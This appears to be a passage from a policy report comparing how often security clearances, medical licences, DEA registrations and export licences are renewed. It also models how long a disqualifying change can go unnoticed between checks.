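Every five years, each clearance holder has to submit a new questionnaire, either Standard Form 86 or its replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. For contractors, the five years run from the date of the last questionnaire, according to DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). The interval is the same at every clearance level. Compared with the old statutory cycle, people with Top Secret clearances file just as often, those with Secret clearances twice as often, and those with Confidential clearances three times as often.

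Contractors noticed the increase, and DCSA's guidance includes the question of why the form is due "more frequent than before" and whether the agency had considered the effect on their work. DCSA replied that ODNI and OPM require the five-year interval. It also gave two practical reasons: up-to-date information from the holder makes the automated and time-based checks more effective, and investigators spend less effort finding people whose details are current. The agency has had trouble contacting some people after an alert, which suggests that the second reason is real. DCSA did not directly answer the question about the effect on contractors' work.

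The new questionnaire is not a renewal, because it does not in itself lead to a fresh decision. For contractors, DCSA says that the company submits the form, DCSA adds it to its records to support continuous vetting, and the company can see that the date has changed. If the form reveals a problem, the agency can investigate, as it would after any other report. Otherwise, the clearance continues. Agencies also gather information on a schedule through an annual vetting appraisal of national security staff.

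A clearance therefore no longer has a fixed validity period and can last as long as the job, provided no problems arise and the holder keeps up with the paperwork. This removes the need to reinvestigate millions of people who have done nothing to cause concern. But unused clearances no longer lapse automatically. The Performance Accountability Council's count of people eligible for national security positions at the Department of War includes some who have left but remain in the system because their eligibility hasn't ended. Eligibility alone doesn't let a former employee read classified files, but the agency has to keep track of who has left.

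### Review intervals in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom appears to have kept scheduled reviews. Officials with Security Check, the clearance for regular access to secret material, seem usually to be reviewed every ten years, or more often for some contractors. Those with Developed Vetting, the more intrusive process for people with frequent access to top secret material, seem to be reviewed every seven years. If so, the British interval is the same as the old American one at the secret level and two years longer at the top secret level.

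## Renewal of professional licences and registrations

American doctors generally renew their licences every one to three years, depending on the state. A doctor in North Carolina can usually renew online in 10 to 15 minutes. The US government used to investigate security clearance holders much less often, but those investigations included interviews with neighbours.

### State medical licences

North Carolina has one of the shortest renewal periods. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *Physician License Renewal*, doctors renew every year by their birthday and pay $250. They declare any criminal charges or convictions, any action a hospital or regulator has taken against them, and any malpractice judgment or settlement. They also report their continuing medical education (courses and other training that keep them up to date), and need 60 hours every three years. The board sends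 a certified letter to anyone who is 30 days late. If the doctor doesn't reply within another 30 days, the licence becomes inactive and the doctor must stop practising.

Florida renews doctors' licences every two years. Under the Florida Board of Medicine's *General Renewal Requirements*, doctors must have practised, or taught at an accredited medical school, for at least two of the previous four years. Those who haven't must pass an examination set by the Federation of State Medical Boards.

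Illinois requires doctors to complete 150 hours of continuing education in each three-year cycle, according to FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026). Of the 67 boards in the overview (some states have two), 63 require at least 15 hours a year. Indiana does not require a set number of hours.

In New York, a professional licence lasts for life unless the state takes it away, but a doctor must also hold a current registration to practise (New York State Senate, *Duration and registration of a license*, 2024). Doctors renew this registration every two years and most other professionals every three, according to the state's education department (NYSED). A retired doctor can therefore let the registration lapse and remain licensed.

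### How much the boards check

Most of what a doctor declares at renewal is hard for a board to verify without searching for it, and some boards search more thoroughly than others.

Some medical boards search a doctor's criminal record before granting a licence but not at renewal. The North Carolina Medical Board uses licence applicants' fingerprints to search state and federal records, according to its *Fingerprint Requirements* (2026). At renewal, it relies on doctors to declare charges and convictions. The Maryland Board of Physicians' *Criminal History Records Checks* states that renewal doesn't require a new check. A Maryland doctor licensed at 30 who renews on time until 65 could therefore go 35 years without the board repeating its search.

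Some states have become stricter. The Texas Medical Board now wants new fingerprints from doctors who last gave them before 2018. Florida extended background screening to nearly all its health professions in July 2025, and existing licence holders must complete it before their next renewal, according to FLHealthSource, the state's website for health professionals. The fingerprints are valid for five years. Keeping them on file for another five costs $43.25, compared with roughly $60 to $90 for a new scan. Under *Fla. Stat. 456.0135*, the state will also enrol the stored fingerprints in an FBI programme that reports new arrests, once Florida's police agency joins it. That would give the state something close to the continuous vetting of clearance holders, and whether doctors renewed every two years or every five would no longer matter much for detecting arrests.

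New York checks for professional misconduct before it renews a doctor's registration. The education department must request and review any relevant information from New York and elsewhere, and must report any signs of misconduct to the state's medical conduct office within seven days. But the department can't delay the registration for more than 30 days unless that office finds grounds for emergency action.

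Boards rarely seem to verify continuing education. Colorado, which began requiring doctors to complete 30 hours every two years in January 2026, lets its board audit up to 5 percent of renewals a year. A doctor who invents the hours risks a charge of unprofessional conduct, but if the board chose doctors at random, each would be audited on average at most once in 20 renewals, or 40 years.

Self-declaration still has some value. A doctor who hides a conviction has also lied to the board, which makes the case easier to prove if the conviction comes to light. Because declarations are made regularly, a North Carolina doctor who answers honestly will also reveal a new felony charge within about a year.

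### Hospitals and insurers

A licence lets a doctor practise medicine, but each hospital decides whether the doctor may work there and which procedures he or she may perform. Each insurer also decides whether to include the doctor in its network. Hospitals and insurers recheck the doctor's credentials at intervals, usually by confirming licences and training with the organisations that provided them.

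In late 2022, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, appears to have raised the maximum interval between a hospital's decisions on reappointing a doctor from two years to three, unless state law requires a shorter one. Federal law appears to require hospitals to make more frequent searches, at least every two years, of the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. The Joint Commission also expects them to review data on each doctor's performance between decisions. A hospital that collects good enough data should therefore notice a doubling in a surgeon's complication rate well before reappointment.

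Insurers usually follow the standard set by the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits health plans. The standard seems to allow up to three years between credentialing decisions and also limits how old the evidence can be at each decision. In July 2025 NCQA appears to have cut this age limit from 180 days to 120 for health plans, and from 120 to 90 for companies that verify credentials on their behalf. It also began requiring checks at least monthly for sanctions, exclusion from government health programmes and expired licences.

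A validity period alone doesn't limit how old a check can be when an insurer relies on it, so the age limit is needed as well. Suppose an insurer confirms on January 1 that a doctor has a clean disciplinary record, but its committee doesn't meet to approve the doctor until late June. Under a 180-day limit, the insurer could rely on the January search and leave the approval in place for three years, so the search would be almost three and a half years old at the next decision. A 120-day limit would reduce the maximum age only modestly, to about three years and four months. Monthly checks are much more useful for detecting sanctions, because the insurer should learn of one within about a month of its appearance in the records it searches. They don't detect declining skills in a doctor whom no regulator has disciplined.

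### Drug-enforcement registration

Doctors who prescribe opioids and scientists who study controlled drugs need a federal registration as well as a state licence. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues both types of registration, but for different lengths of time. US law divides controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin, and Schedules II to V contain drugs that doctors can prescribe. The table lists the periods and fees in force in June 2026, from *Application for registration; time for application; expiration date; registration for independent activities* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

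| Registered activity | Period | Fee | Fee per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice, hospital, pharmacy or teaching institution | 3 years | $888 | $296 |
| Research, Schedule I | 1 year | $296 | $296 |
| Research, Schedules II to V | 1 year | $296 | $296 |
| Distribution | 1 year | $1,850 | $1,850 |
| Manufacturing | 1 year | $3,699 | $3,699 |

The first registration can be shorter or longer than the usual term because the DEA spreads expiry dates across the calendar. A practitioner's first period lasts 28 to 39 months, and a researcher's can last about 3 to 15 months.

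DEA requires researchers to renew their registrations every year and doctors every three years, but gives no reason for the difference in its rule. The U.S. Code's *Persons required to register* requires manufacturers and distributors to register every year, and lets the government set a period of one to three years for those who dispense drugs. Fees don't explain the difference between researchers and doctors, since both pay the same amount per year.

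Hazard only partly explains these renewal periods. The one-year period applies to research on drugs that any pharmacy stocks, as well as to laboratories that keep heroin. And a doctor with a three-year registration may conduct research on the Schedule II to V drugs it covers. Two people could therefore do similar experiments with the same opioid, but the one registered as a researcher would renew every year and the one registered as a practitioner every three years.

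A better argument for the shorter period is that research changes, whereas a family doctor's prescribing may change little from year to year. A Schedule I registration covers only substances for which the scientist has an approved research protocol. Scientists who plan to make or import a Schedule II drug as part of their research must state how much they will need during the registration period, and yearly renewal keeps those estimates current.

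The sizes of the two groups probably matter too. The DEA counted 1,301,380 registered practitioners and 8,829 registered researchers in February 2019. Making every practitioner renew annually would have added roughly 870,000 renewals a year, while moving the researchers to a three-year period would have removed fewer than 6,000.

The U.S. Congress made research with Schedule I drugs easier in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), but the one-year registration period was still in the regulations in June 2026. Under the act, a scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration can begin certain projects with other Schedule I drugs 30 days after notifying the government. The projects must have federal funding, be run by one of three federal departments, or involve a drug that regulators have cleared for human trials. An unregistered scientist can send the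 same notice, and the government then has 45 days to register the applicant or start proceedings to refuse.

Congress also widened what one registration can cover. A registered researcher can authorise colleagues at the same institution to work under the registration, unless the government objects within 30 days. The researcher is responsible for what those colleagues do with the drugs and could lose the registration as a result. The act also allows one registration to cover several sites in the same city or county, and generally drops the requirement for a new inspection when a researcher adds a drug from the same schedule or a less restricted one. DEA will therefore learn less from separate applications and depend more on the registered researcher to know who is doing what.

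Not all of this has happened in practice. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), which campaigns for easier access, reports in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that the government had six months to write the rules but had still not implemented key research provisions a year after the act passed. In SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines*, a researcher describes notifying the government under the new procedure and never getting a reply. The researcher had also submitted an ordinary application in case the new procedure didn't work.

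DEA has tied its new registration for medical marijuana businesses to their state licences. If a business loses its state licence or lets it expire, its federal registration is automatically suspended. DEA doesn't have to wait for a renewal or make a new decision, but it still has to find out what happened to the state licence.

### Revalidation in the United Kingdom

British doctors pay their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), a fee each year to stay registered. Every five years they must also revalidate by showing that they are up to date and fit to practise. This period is longer than in any of the American states above, but the GMC sees far more evidence at the end of it.

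Doctors collect the evidence as they go and discuss it each year with an appraiser. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 950 Lft 10-2-2* (2015), which gives instructions for military doctors, lists patient feedback and a review of complaints and compliments as part of this evidence. The GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for appraisal and revalidation* describes the meeting as "not a pass or fail exercise" and says that it should help doctors develop as well as provide assurance about their work. According to the RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, doctors can revalidate with fewer than five appraisals if they missed one for a good reason, such as parental leave.

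At the end of the cycle, a responsible officer makes a recommendation to the GMC. The officer is a senior doctor, usually at the organisation where the doctor under review works. Under the GMC's *Guidance for doctors*, the officer considers the appraisals, the supporting evidence, any outstanding concerns and information from every organisation where the doctor has practised. The officer can recommend revalidation, ask for more time, or report that the doctor isn't engaging with the process, and the GMC then decides. The GMC doesn't normally charge doctors for this, according to the BMA's *Revalidation for doctors*, although the appraisals take up doctors' and employers' time.

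A doctor who changes jobs keeps the same revalidation date. The new employer's responsible officer has to make a recommendation by then, even if the doctor arrived only recently. In the select agent system, by contrast, a scientist may need a completely new check after moving. The British arrangement avoids repeating work, but it depends on the old employer passing on its information about the doctor.

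Doctors keep their licences while a decision is deferred. An officer may ask for a deferral because the doctor hasn't finished collecting evidence, or because a local disciplinary process is still under way. Doctors can therefore keep their licences past the five-year limit in some of the cases where the regulator has most reason to want a decision. Deferral is fairer to a doctor who turns out to have done nothing wrong, and the GMC can investigate a serious allegation without waiting for revalidation.

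A responsible officer can at any time report a doctor who isn't engaging with revalidation. If the GMC agrees, it can withdraw the doctor's licence, though the doctor can appeal. A doctor who loses their licence can stay on the register but can't practise. Doctors who have neither a responsible officer nor another approved doctor to recommend them instead send the GMC annual returns and take an assessment.

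### Does renewal make doctors better?

The main evaluation of revalidation is UMbRELLA's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), a three-year, GMC-funded study by a group of British researchers. It found that most doctors were now part of a formal system. In the group's survey of licensed doctors, 90.3 percent had had an appraisal at some point, and 95.4 percent of those, or about 86 percent of all respondents, had had one in the past year, according to the GMC's *Shaping the future of medical revalidation interim report*.

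It is much less clear whether appraisal improved doctors' work. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that 42 percent of those surveyed said they had changed their practice as a result of their most recent appraisal, and fewer than half agreed that appraisal was an effective way to improve it. The final report found that the changes were overwhelmingly to the amount or content of doctors' continuing education, according to The Medical Republic's *Revalidation process in UK not meeting its goals*. A doctor who attends a different course after an appraisal counts as having changed something, even if patients receive the same care.

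More than 26,000 doctors answered the survey, but they were only 16 percent of those invited, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016). Doctors who answer a survey about appraisal may well take appraisal more seriously than those who ignore it. The respondents were also describing their own behaviour, and since they were already subject to revalidation, their answers can't show what they would have done without it. The evaluation couldn't establish whether revalidation had achieved its objectives, and it found that doctors and patient organisations were still confused about what those objectives were, according to National Health Executive's *Value of revalidation remains unknown, according to GMC review* (2018).

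According to the GMC's summary of the evaluation, women, younger doctors and doctors from ethnic minorities were more likely to have their revalidation deferred, wherever they had qualified. A system that relies on an employer's knowledge also works least well for people who change employers most often. Pulse noted that some doctors outside the usual employment structures, including locums, who fill temporary staffing gaps, had trouble getting an annual appraisal at all.

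Studies of American specialty certificates come closer to a proper comparison. These certificates are separate from state licences and show that a doctor is qualified in a particular field. The American Board of Internal Medicine issued them for life until 1990, when it began issuing certificates that expired after ten years. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Gray and colleagues compared about 950 internists who certified in 1991, and so had to recertify, with a similar number who certified in 1989 and did not. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by about the same amount among both groups' patients. The cost of care grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to recertify, a difference of about 2.5 percent of the average cost. In the same journal that year, Hayes and colleagues compared 105 internists at four hospitals for military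 veterans on ten measures of primary care, and found no significant difference between those with lifetime certificates and those whose certificates expired.

McDonald and colleagues appear to have followed roughly 48,000 internists in a 2018 study and found that those who hadn't passed the recertification exam within ten years were about twice as likely to be disciplined by a state board. But this doesn't show that taking the exam made anyone behave better, because doctors who are organised and conscientious enough to study for it may have been less likely to get into trouble anyway. The exam might still help identify doctors who need a closer look, even if it doesn't improve their conduct.

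### What medical renewals test

A state renewal mainly shows that a doctor still wants the licence, has paid for it and claims to have completed the required training. It also gives the doctor a regular occasion to report a conviction or disciplinary action, and in states such as Florida someone checks part of the answer. Few renewals test whether a doctor is still competent. Florida's examination applies only to people who have been away from medicine for a long time, and continuing education hours only record attendance. British revalidation and American hospital reviews come closer to testing competence because they use performance data and feedback from colleagues and patients about the doctor's actual work.

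Medical renewals hardly deal with purpose. If the virologist from the earlier example were also a licensed doctor in North Carolina, she would have to declare her indictment within about a year. She wouldn't have to mention her new project, because her medical licence never depended on the old one. Of the approvals in this section, only DEA's research registrations come close to testing purpose. For Schedule I drugs, they do this through the research protocol, and a scientist who wants to study another Schedule I drug generally needs approval for a new protocol first. For projects that qualify under the 2025 act, a scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration need only give the government 30 days' notice before starting, but the notice must name the drug and show that the project qualifies.

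## How long export licences last

A US licence to export dual-use goods or technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, generally lasts four years. That is a year longer than an approval to work with select agents, but an export licence covers much less because it approves a particular transaction. Even if the licence has years left, it doesn't allow the exporter to send something else or to send the same thing to someone else.

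### What a licence covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences. Under BIS's *Part 750*, a licence covers the items, uses and parties that the exporter described in the application, and BIS can add conditions that narrow it. BIS considers the item, the recipient's planned use, the reliability of everyone involved and any available intelligence. It can also refer the application to other departments. An interagency group called the Shield reviews exports that raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons. If a department doesn't respond within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. BIS must settle the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, although time spent on some steps, such as checks on the recipient, may not count towards that limit.

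BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* show how narrow an export licence can be. If the technology needed to maintain licensed equipment also requires a licence, the company must have that technology listed on its licence before sending it. A company licensed to supply three customers needs further approval to add a fourth, unless the sale to the fourth doesn't require a licence.

Exporters can make a few minor changes without asking, such as lowering the price or updating a customer's address within the same country. Most other changes require a replacement licence. If a customer has merged with another company or changed owners, the exporter should submit a new application.

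A licence for goods also sets a maximum quantity and value. A licence for ten fermenters, which are tanks for growing bacteria, runs out when the exporter has shipped ten. Licences for technology and software have no such limit, so they end automatically only on their expiry date.

### Deemed exports

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or software to a foreign national within the United States. An engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague may be exporting it, and their employer may need a licence first. A deemed export licence is the export approval most similar to giving a researcher access to something hazardous, because the government decides whether a particular person may learn particular things. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models also divided users by nationality.

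Whether a company needs a licence depends on the technology and the employee's nationality. The need generally ends when the employee becomes a permanent resident or citizen. In 2013 BIS created an exception that lets universities release some controlled technology and source code to full-time foreign employees without a licence, but it declined a request to extend the exception to other employers. A foreign scientist who leaves a university for a biotechnology company may therefore need a licence to continue the same kind of work.

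Licences to share technology with an organisation abroad can cover many more people. If a US company has a licence to send technology to a German manufacturer, the manufacturer can generally share the technology with its permanent foreign employees at the sites listed on the licence. The workforce may change considerably in four years, and BIS may not have reviewed the newcomers individually.

### From two years to four

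Until 2013 a licence generally lasted two years, and BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance and/or Denial* (2011) said that the agency would not generally grant longer periods. This was awkward for companies with foreign employees, which had to apply again when a licence expired even if the employee's job and the technology had not changed. In December 2003 BIS reported that about 30 percent of the deemed export applications it processed were for renewals or for upgrades to more advanced technology. Renewals had increased mainly because employees were waiting longer for permanent residency or citizenship, often more than two years.

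Companies applied for upgrades because technology was advancing quickly, and they needed permission to show foreign employees the newer versions so that those employees could keep working on current products. BIS introduced a faster process for both kinds of application and let companies request an extension to match the expiry date of an employee's visa.

A longer validity period reduces renewals but not upgrades, and BIS gave only a combined figure for the two, 30 percent of applications. If each made up half of that, even licences that never expired would have removed only 15 of every 100 applications. The figure also measures only workload, not how often a second review led BIS to change its mind about someone.

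BIS extended the period from two years to four in a rule published in April 2013. Its stated reason was the government's transfer of less sensitive military items from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's, rather than anything to do with foreign employees. State Department licences already lasted four years, so if BIS had kept its two-year period, manufacturers of the transferred aircraft parts would have had to renew twice as often, just after the government had decided that the parts needed less control.

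Three commenters supported the change and none opposed it. One wanted BIS to set a default of ten years for exporters replacing a State Department agreement, since those agreements could last that long. BIS refused, saying that a fixed default would give the reviewing agencies less flexibility and save little work, because exporters would have to supply the same information as in an ordinary request for a longer period. BIS said it chose four years to be consistent with the State Department, and it gave no estimate of how often a recipient's circumstances change in that time.

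BIS makes exceptions to the four-year term. As of March 2026, licences for items in short supply last one year, and emergency licences expire by the end of the calendar month after the month of issue. An exporter who wants more than four years, for example to complete a long project, can request it in the application or while the licence is still valid. The exporter can't use an extension to change anything else, such as the parties or the destination.

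The November 2024 version of BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* made another exception to the general four-year period, usually limiting licences for certain firearms and related items to one year. By March 2026 that limit was no longer in the regulations, so the four-year period applied. The government had changed its policy on how often to review these exports, though firearms were no less dangerous.

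### Military items and European licences

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) licenses exports of military items. In the table below, the general rule for these licences comes from eCFR's *§ 123.21 Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*, and the rule for foreign employees comes from DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012). The European periods come from EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* and two British government pages, *Standard individual export licences (SIELs)* and *Open individual export licence (OIEL)*.

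| Licence | Usual period |
|---|---|
| US, dual-use items | 4 years |
| US, military items | 4 years, or until the exporter has shipped the full quantity or value |
| US, military technology for a foreign employee in the country (2012 guidance) | 4 years, or until the employee's authorised stay ends, if sooner |
| EU, dual-use items, individual or global | Up to 2 years |
| UK, standard individual licence for permanent exports | 2 years, or until the exporter has shipped the full quantity |
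| UK, open individual licence | 3 to 5 years |

DDTC's rule for foreign employees also addresses the mismatch that BIS described in 2003. BIS let companies request a licence that lasted as long as the visa, while DDTC ended the licence when the employee's permission to stay in the country ended, unless the employee had renewed that permission, or applied to renew it, without a gap. The approval therefore depended on one of the facts that justified it, much as the DEA's registration of a medical marijuana business depends on the state licence. This condition is practical because employers already have to keep track of their employees' permission to work.

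If the employee was staying past the licence's expiry date, DDTC wanted a renewal application at least 60 days before that date. Applications had to include the employee's CV, a job description and a detailed account of the technical data. DDTC would therefore learn at renewal what the employee was working on, which the FBI's repeat check for select agents doesn't cover.

An EU individual authorisation covers exports to one end user outside the EU, while a global authorisation can cover several items, countries and users. The rules apply to researchers who send controlled technology abroad electronically or carry it there. But the EU doesn't appear to have a general equivalent of the deemed export. A scientist in Paris could probably explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory without an authorisation. The scientist would need one to email the details to the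 colleague's home country.

The British licences are less intuitive, because the broader open licence lasts longer than the standard one. A standard licence covers a specific quantity for a specific recipient, while the government suggests an open licence for exporters who regularly send similar items to the same customer. If the period depended only on how much could go wrong, the open licence would probably be shorter. The difference is probably for convenience, since one order rarely takes more than two years to deliver, but a trading relationship can continue for much longer.

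### How a licence ends early

A false or misleading statement in the application makes a BIS licence void from the day it was issued, so everything the exporter sent under it may have been exported illegally. Until someone discovers the false statement, the licence looks the same as any other.

BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. If the goods are already on a ship, it can order the exporter to unload them or bring them back. But once a foreign employee has learned how a process works, revoking the licence only stops the company from teaching them more. The timing of a review therefore matters more for technology than for goods, because most of the knowledge may already have been passed on by the time a licence is revoked.

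Convictions and government blacklists can end permission too. BIS can revoke a licence if someone with an interest in it is convicted of certain offences, and can stop that person from applying for another for up to ten years. A licence that lets a foreign manufacturer share technology with its permanent foreign employees excludes anyone whom US law bars from receiving it. An employee who is added to a blacklist therefore loses access even if BIS doesn't change the licence. The manufacturer has to notice the listing, though, so it may need to check its staff against the lists regularly.

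A change to the control lists can shorten an approval even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. When the government moved military items to the Commerce Department's list, State Department approvals for those items generally ended two years after the change, or on their original expiry date if that was earlier, according to Akin Gump's *Validity of State Department Export Authorizations*. For military aircraft and gas turbine engines, the deadline was October 15, 2015. A company whose agreement covered only transferred items and had eight years left would have lost six years. If only some of the items had moved, the company could keep the agreement going by amending it.

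A list change can also help the exporter. If BIS stops requiring a licence for an item, conditions that applied only because of the old licence no longer bind the exporter or the customer. If BIS changes only an item's classification number, the exporter can keep using the existing licence.

### A project that moves to more sensitive technology

Suppose a US biotechnology company employs a foreign engineer, and BIS gives it a four-year licence to show him technology for designing large fermenters. In month 16 the company wants to move him to a project on equipment that dries bacteria into powder. Food companies use such equipment, but a weapons programme could use it too. Showing him this technology also requires a licence because of his nationality.

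The first licence lets the engineer work on fermenters until month 48, but it doesn't cover the drying equipment. The company would break the law if it showed him those designs without BIS's approval. A decision can take 90 days, so the company should apply by about month 13. BIS then examines the new technology, its purpose and the latest information about the engineer and the company. It can approve the request, with or without conditions, or refuse it. A refusal wouldn't in itself end his work on fermenters.

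BIS therefore reviews the change before it happens, almost three years before the licence expires. A shorter licence would add nothing in this case, because the company has to apply in month 13 whether its licence lasts two years or four.

The validity period matters if the company doesn't apply, perhaps because it doesn't realise the new project needs approval or because it decides to take the risk. BIS would probably learn nothing until the company tried to renew the fermenter licence near month 48, up to 32 months after the change. Under the old two-year period, the delay would have been at most eight months. Either way, the renewal would reveal the problem only if the company described the engineer's actual work.

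Gradual changes are harder to handle. Suppose the engineer stays on the fermenter project, and the designs become a little more advanced every few months. He never obviously starts something new, so the company has to judge when the technology has gone beyond what it described to BIS. (An AI provider might upgrade its model without the researcher doing anything.) A precise description makes the limit easier to recognise, but the company will reach it sooner and have to apply again, as many did for upgrades in 2003. BIS discourages vaguer wording, warning that phrases such as "including but not limited to" cause delays or lead it to impose more conditions.

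If the engineer leaves for a competitor in month 20, the licence stays with his old employer, and the competitor will need its own before showing him controlled technology. If he becomes a permanent resident in month 30, his employer will no longer need a licence for him, and there will be no more renewals at which BIS can ask what he is working on.

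## How out of date each approval can become

A conviction can go unnoticed for almost three years in the select agent system. Under an export licence, a change that the exporter should have reported can go unnoticed for almost four. Both limits hold only if renewal reveals the change. Otherwise, the approver may never find out. The table compares the four systems under US rules.

| System | What the approver approves | Validity period | What renewal rechecks | What runs in between | Longest a change could go unseen |
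|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | A person's access to listed pathogens and toxins | 3 years | FBI records | Laboratory reports, plus staff monitoring for Tier 1 agents | Almost 3 years if it leaves a record, otherwise no limit |
| Security clearances | A person's access to classified information | No fixed period since June 2026 (previously 5, 10 or 15 years) | No renewal, but a new questionnaire every 5 years | Automated record checks and reports from holders and colleagues | About 5 years if only the questionnaire reveals it, no limit if the holder conceals it |
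| State medical licences | A person's right to practise | Usually 1 to 3 years | Mostly the doctor's own declarations | Checks by hospitals and insurers | 1 to 3 years if the doctor declares it, possibly a whole career if not |
| Dual-use export licences | A transaction, or the release of technology to a foreign employee | Usually 4 years | The items, parties and uses in the new application | A duty to apply before making most changes | Almost 4 years, or longer if the new application omits it |

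The government has changed three of these periods. It shortened the period for select agents from five years to three, lengthened the one for export licences from two years to four, and replaced the reinvestigation of clearance holders with continuous vetting. Neither CDC nor BIS estimated how often the people or companies it had approved become ineligible, so neither could say how many out-of-date approvals would remain in force under its new period.

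### A simple model of staleness

Suppose disqualifying changes occur evenly through the year and each renewal detects all of them. If an approval is valid for T years, a change goes undetected for almost T years when it happens the day after a renewal, and for one day when it happens the day before the next. The average delay before detection is therefore T/2 years.

The number of people who hold an approval they are no longer eligible for is the number who become ineligible each year multiplied by the average number of years before the approver finds out. If ten people a year become ineligible and each goes undetected for an average of two years, about 20 people hold such an approval at any time. Their share of all holders is λT/2, where λ is the proportion of holders who become ineligible each year and T is the number of years between checks.

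Monitoring between renewals reduces the share with an unseen change. If event reports or automated checks catch a fraction c of changes as soon as they happen, only the remaining 1 − c go unseen until renewal, and the share falls to λ(1 − c)T/2.

The table shows how many unseen cases there would be at any time in a hypothetical programme with 13,488 approved people, about one and a half times as many as the select agent programme had at the end of 2024. With an assumed λ of 0.5 percent, about 67 people would become ineligible each year.

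| Validity period | No monitoring | Monitoring catches 50% | Monitoring catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 years | 101 | 51 | 20 |
| 5 years | 169 | 84 | 34 |
| 10 years | 337 | 169 | 67 |

Shortening the approval period from five years to three, as the select agent programme did, removes two fifths of the unseen cases. Keeping the five-year period but adding monitoring that catches 80 percent of changes removes four fifths. That leaves 34 unseen cases, the same number as a one-year period with no monitoring.

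This equivalence holds for any λ and any number of people, because changing either affects both options equally. An agency can therefore compare monitoring with a shorter period without knowing how often people become ineligible, but it does need to know this to decide whether either option is worth the cost.

### Alerts and disqualifications

Most of the evidence on λ comes from security clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reported that in late 2025 continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, a hundred people would generate about 4.5 alerts a year.

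This figure isn't λ, because an alert flags something for review and doesn't by itself disqualify anyone. GAO says an alert prompts further investigation, after which the agency may decide that nothing needs to change. For example, a person with an overdue debt may already be repaying it, and an arrest may end without a charge. The Department of Homeland Security rated most of its alerts in a recent quarter as low risk. One person can also set off several alerts. The council's list of metrics includes the number of alerts but not the number of clearances that agencies revoke because of them.

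The number of alerts also depends heavily on how the system works. GAO's Alissa Czyz told Congress in her testimony *Personnel Vetting* (2026) that alerts needing review had more than tripled, from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 between April and June 2025. More enrolments can't explain most of this increase, because the national security workforce was already enrolled by the end of 2022, and agencies had enrolled only about 54,000 people in other public trust jobs by March 2025.

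The number then appears to have fallen just as sharply. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances, estimated the figures by measuring the bars on one of the council's charts, which has no numbers on it. By this method, new actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025 and dropped to roughly 50,000 in the next quarter. A change in the records that the system searches, or in what counts as an alert, is a more likely explanation than such a large improvement in clearance holders' behaviour within three months.

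The data agencies report about continuous vetting may not be reliable either. GAO examined figures from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting figures were inaccurate or incomplete.

### What an Army pilot found

An earlier Army pilot comes closer to measuring λ because it recorded what happened to people's clearances. The Defense Department ran automated checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), the checks found unreported information that counted against 21.7 percent of them (about 730 people). The government suspended or revoked the clearances of 3 percent of those checked (about 100 people) because the information was serious enough. ClearanceJobs took these figures from the Performance Accountability Council's *Suitability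 and Security Processes Review* (2014), a report to the President.

In the model, the 3 percent gives a rough estimate of λ if we assume the pilot found the problems that had built up since each person's last investigation. If everyone had a Secret clearance and a ten-year cycle, the share with an unseen change would be 5λ, so λ would be about 0.6 percent a year. If everyone had a Top Secret clearance and a five-year cycle, λ would be about 1.2 percent a year.

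The true rate could be lower than both estimates, because some people may have got their clearances back after a suspension. It could also be higher, because the checks would have missed problems that left no record.

Only about one in seven of the people with unreported derogatory information had a clearance suspended or revoked. Applying that ratio to the recent rate of 4.5 alerts per hundred people a year gives about 0.6 percent again. The match may be a coincidence, since the pilot counted people and the recent figure counts alerts, and the two systems may have searched different records.

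The rate for select agents is probably lower, because fewer things disqualify someone. A person can lose a clearance over heavy debts, but debts don't make anyone a restricted person. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons in 2024, and 8,902 people held approvals at the end of that year. Even if all 18 had already held an approval, that would be about 0.2 percent of approval holders. If the FBI found such people only at renewal, a three-year approval period would leave about 27 undetected at any time. The actual λ could be higher, since the FBI's count misses some people who lose their eligibility.

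### How much sooner monitoring finds problems

The government's main evidence for continuous vetting is that it finds problems years earlier. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the Defense Department reported that it now collects potentially adverse information an average of three years sooner for people with Top Secret clearances and seven years sooner for those with Secret clearances. A later progress report from the council gives the same numbers as an estimate by DCSA, which is part of the department. Neither report explains the calculation.

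These savings are larger than the simple model allows. If problems arose evenly over time, the average wait under the old cycle would have been two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret, so even a system that found every problem instantly couldn't save more than that.

Late reinvestigations may explain the Top Secret figure. Jones cites a 2017 government job aid that put the Top Secret interval at six years because of a backlog, which would make the average wait three years. But it kept the Secret interval at ten years, so to save seven years on average, the new system would have to find problems about three years after a person's last investigation.

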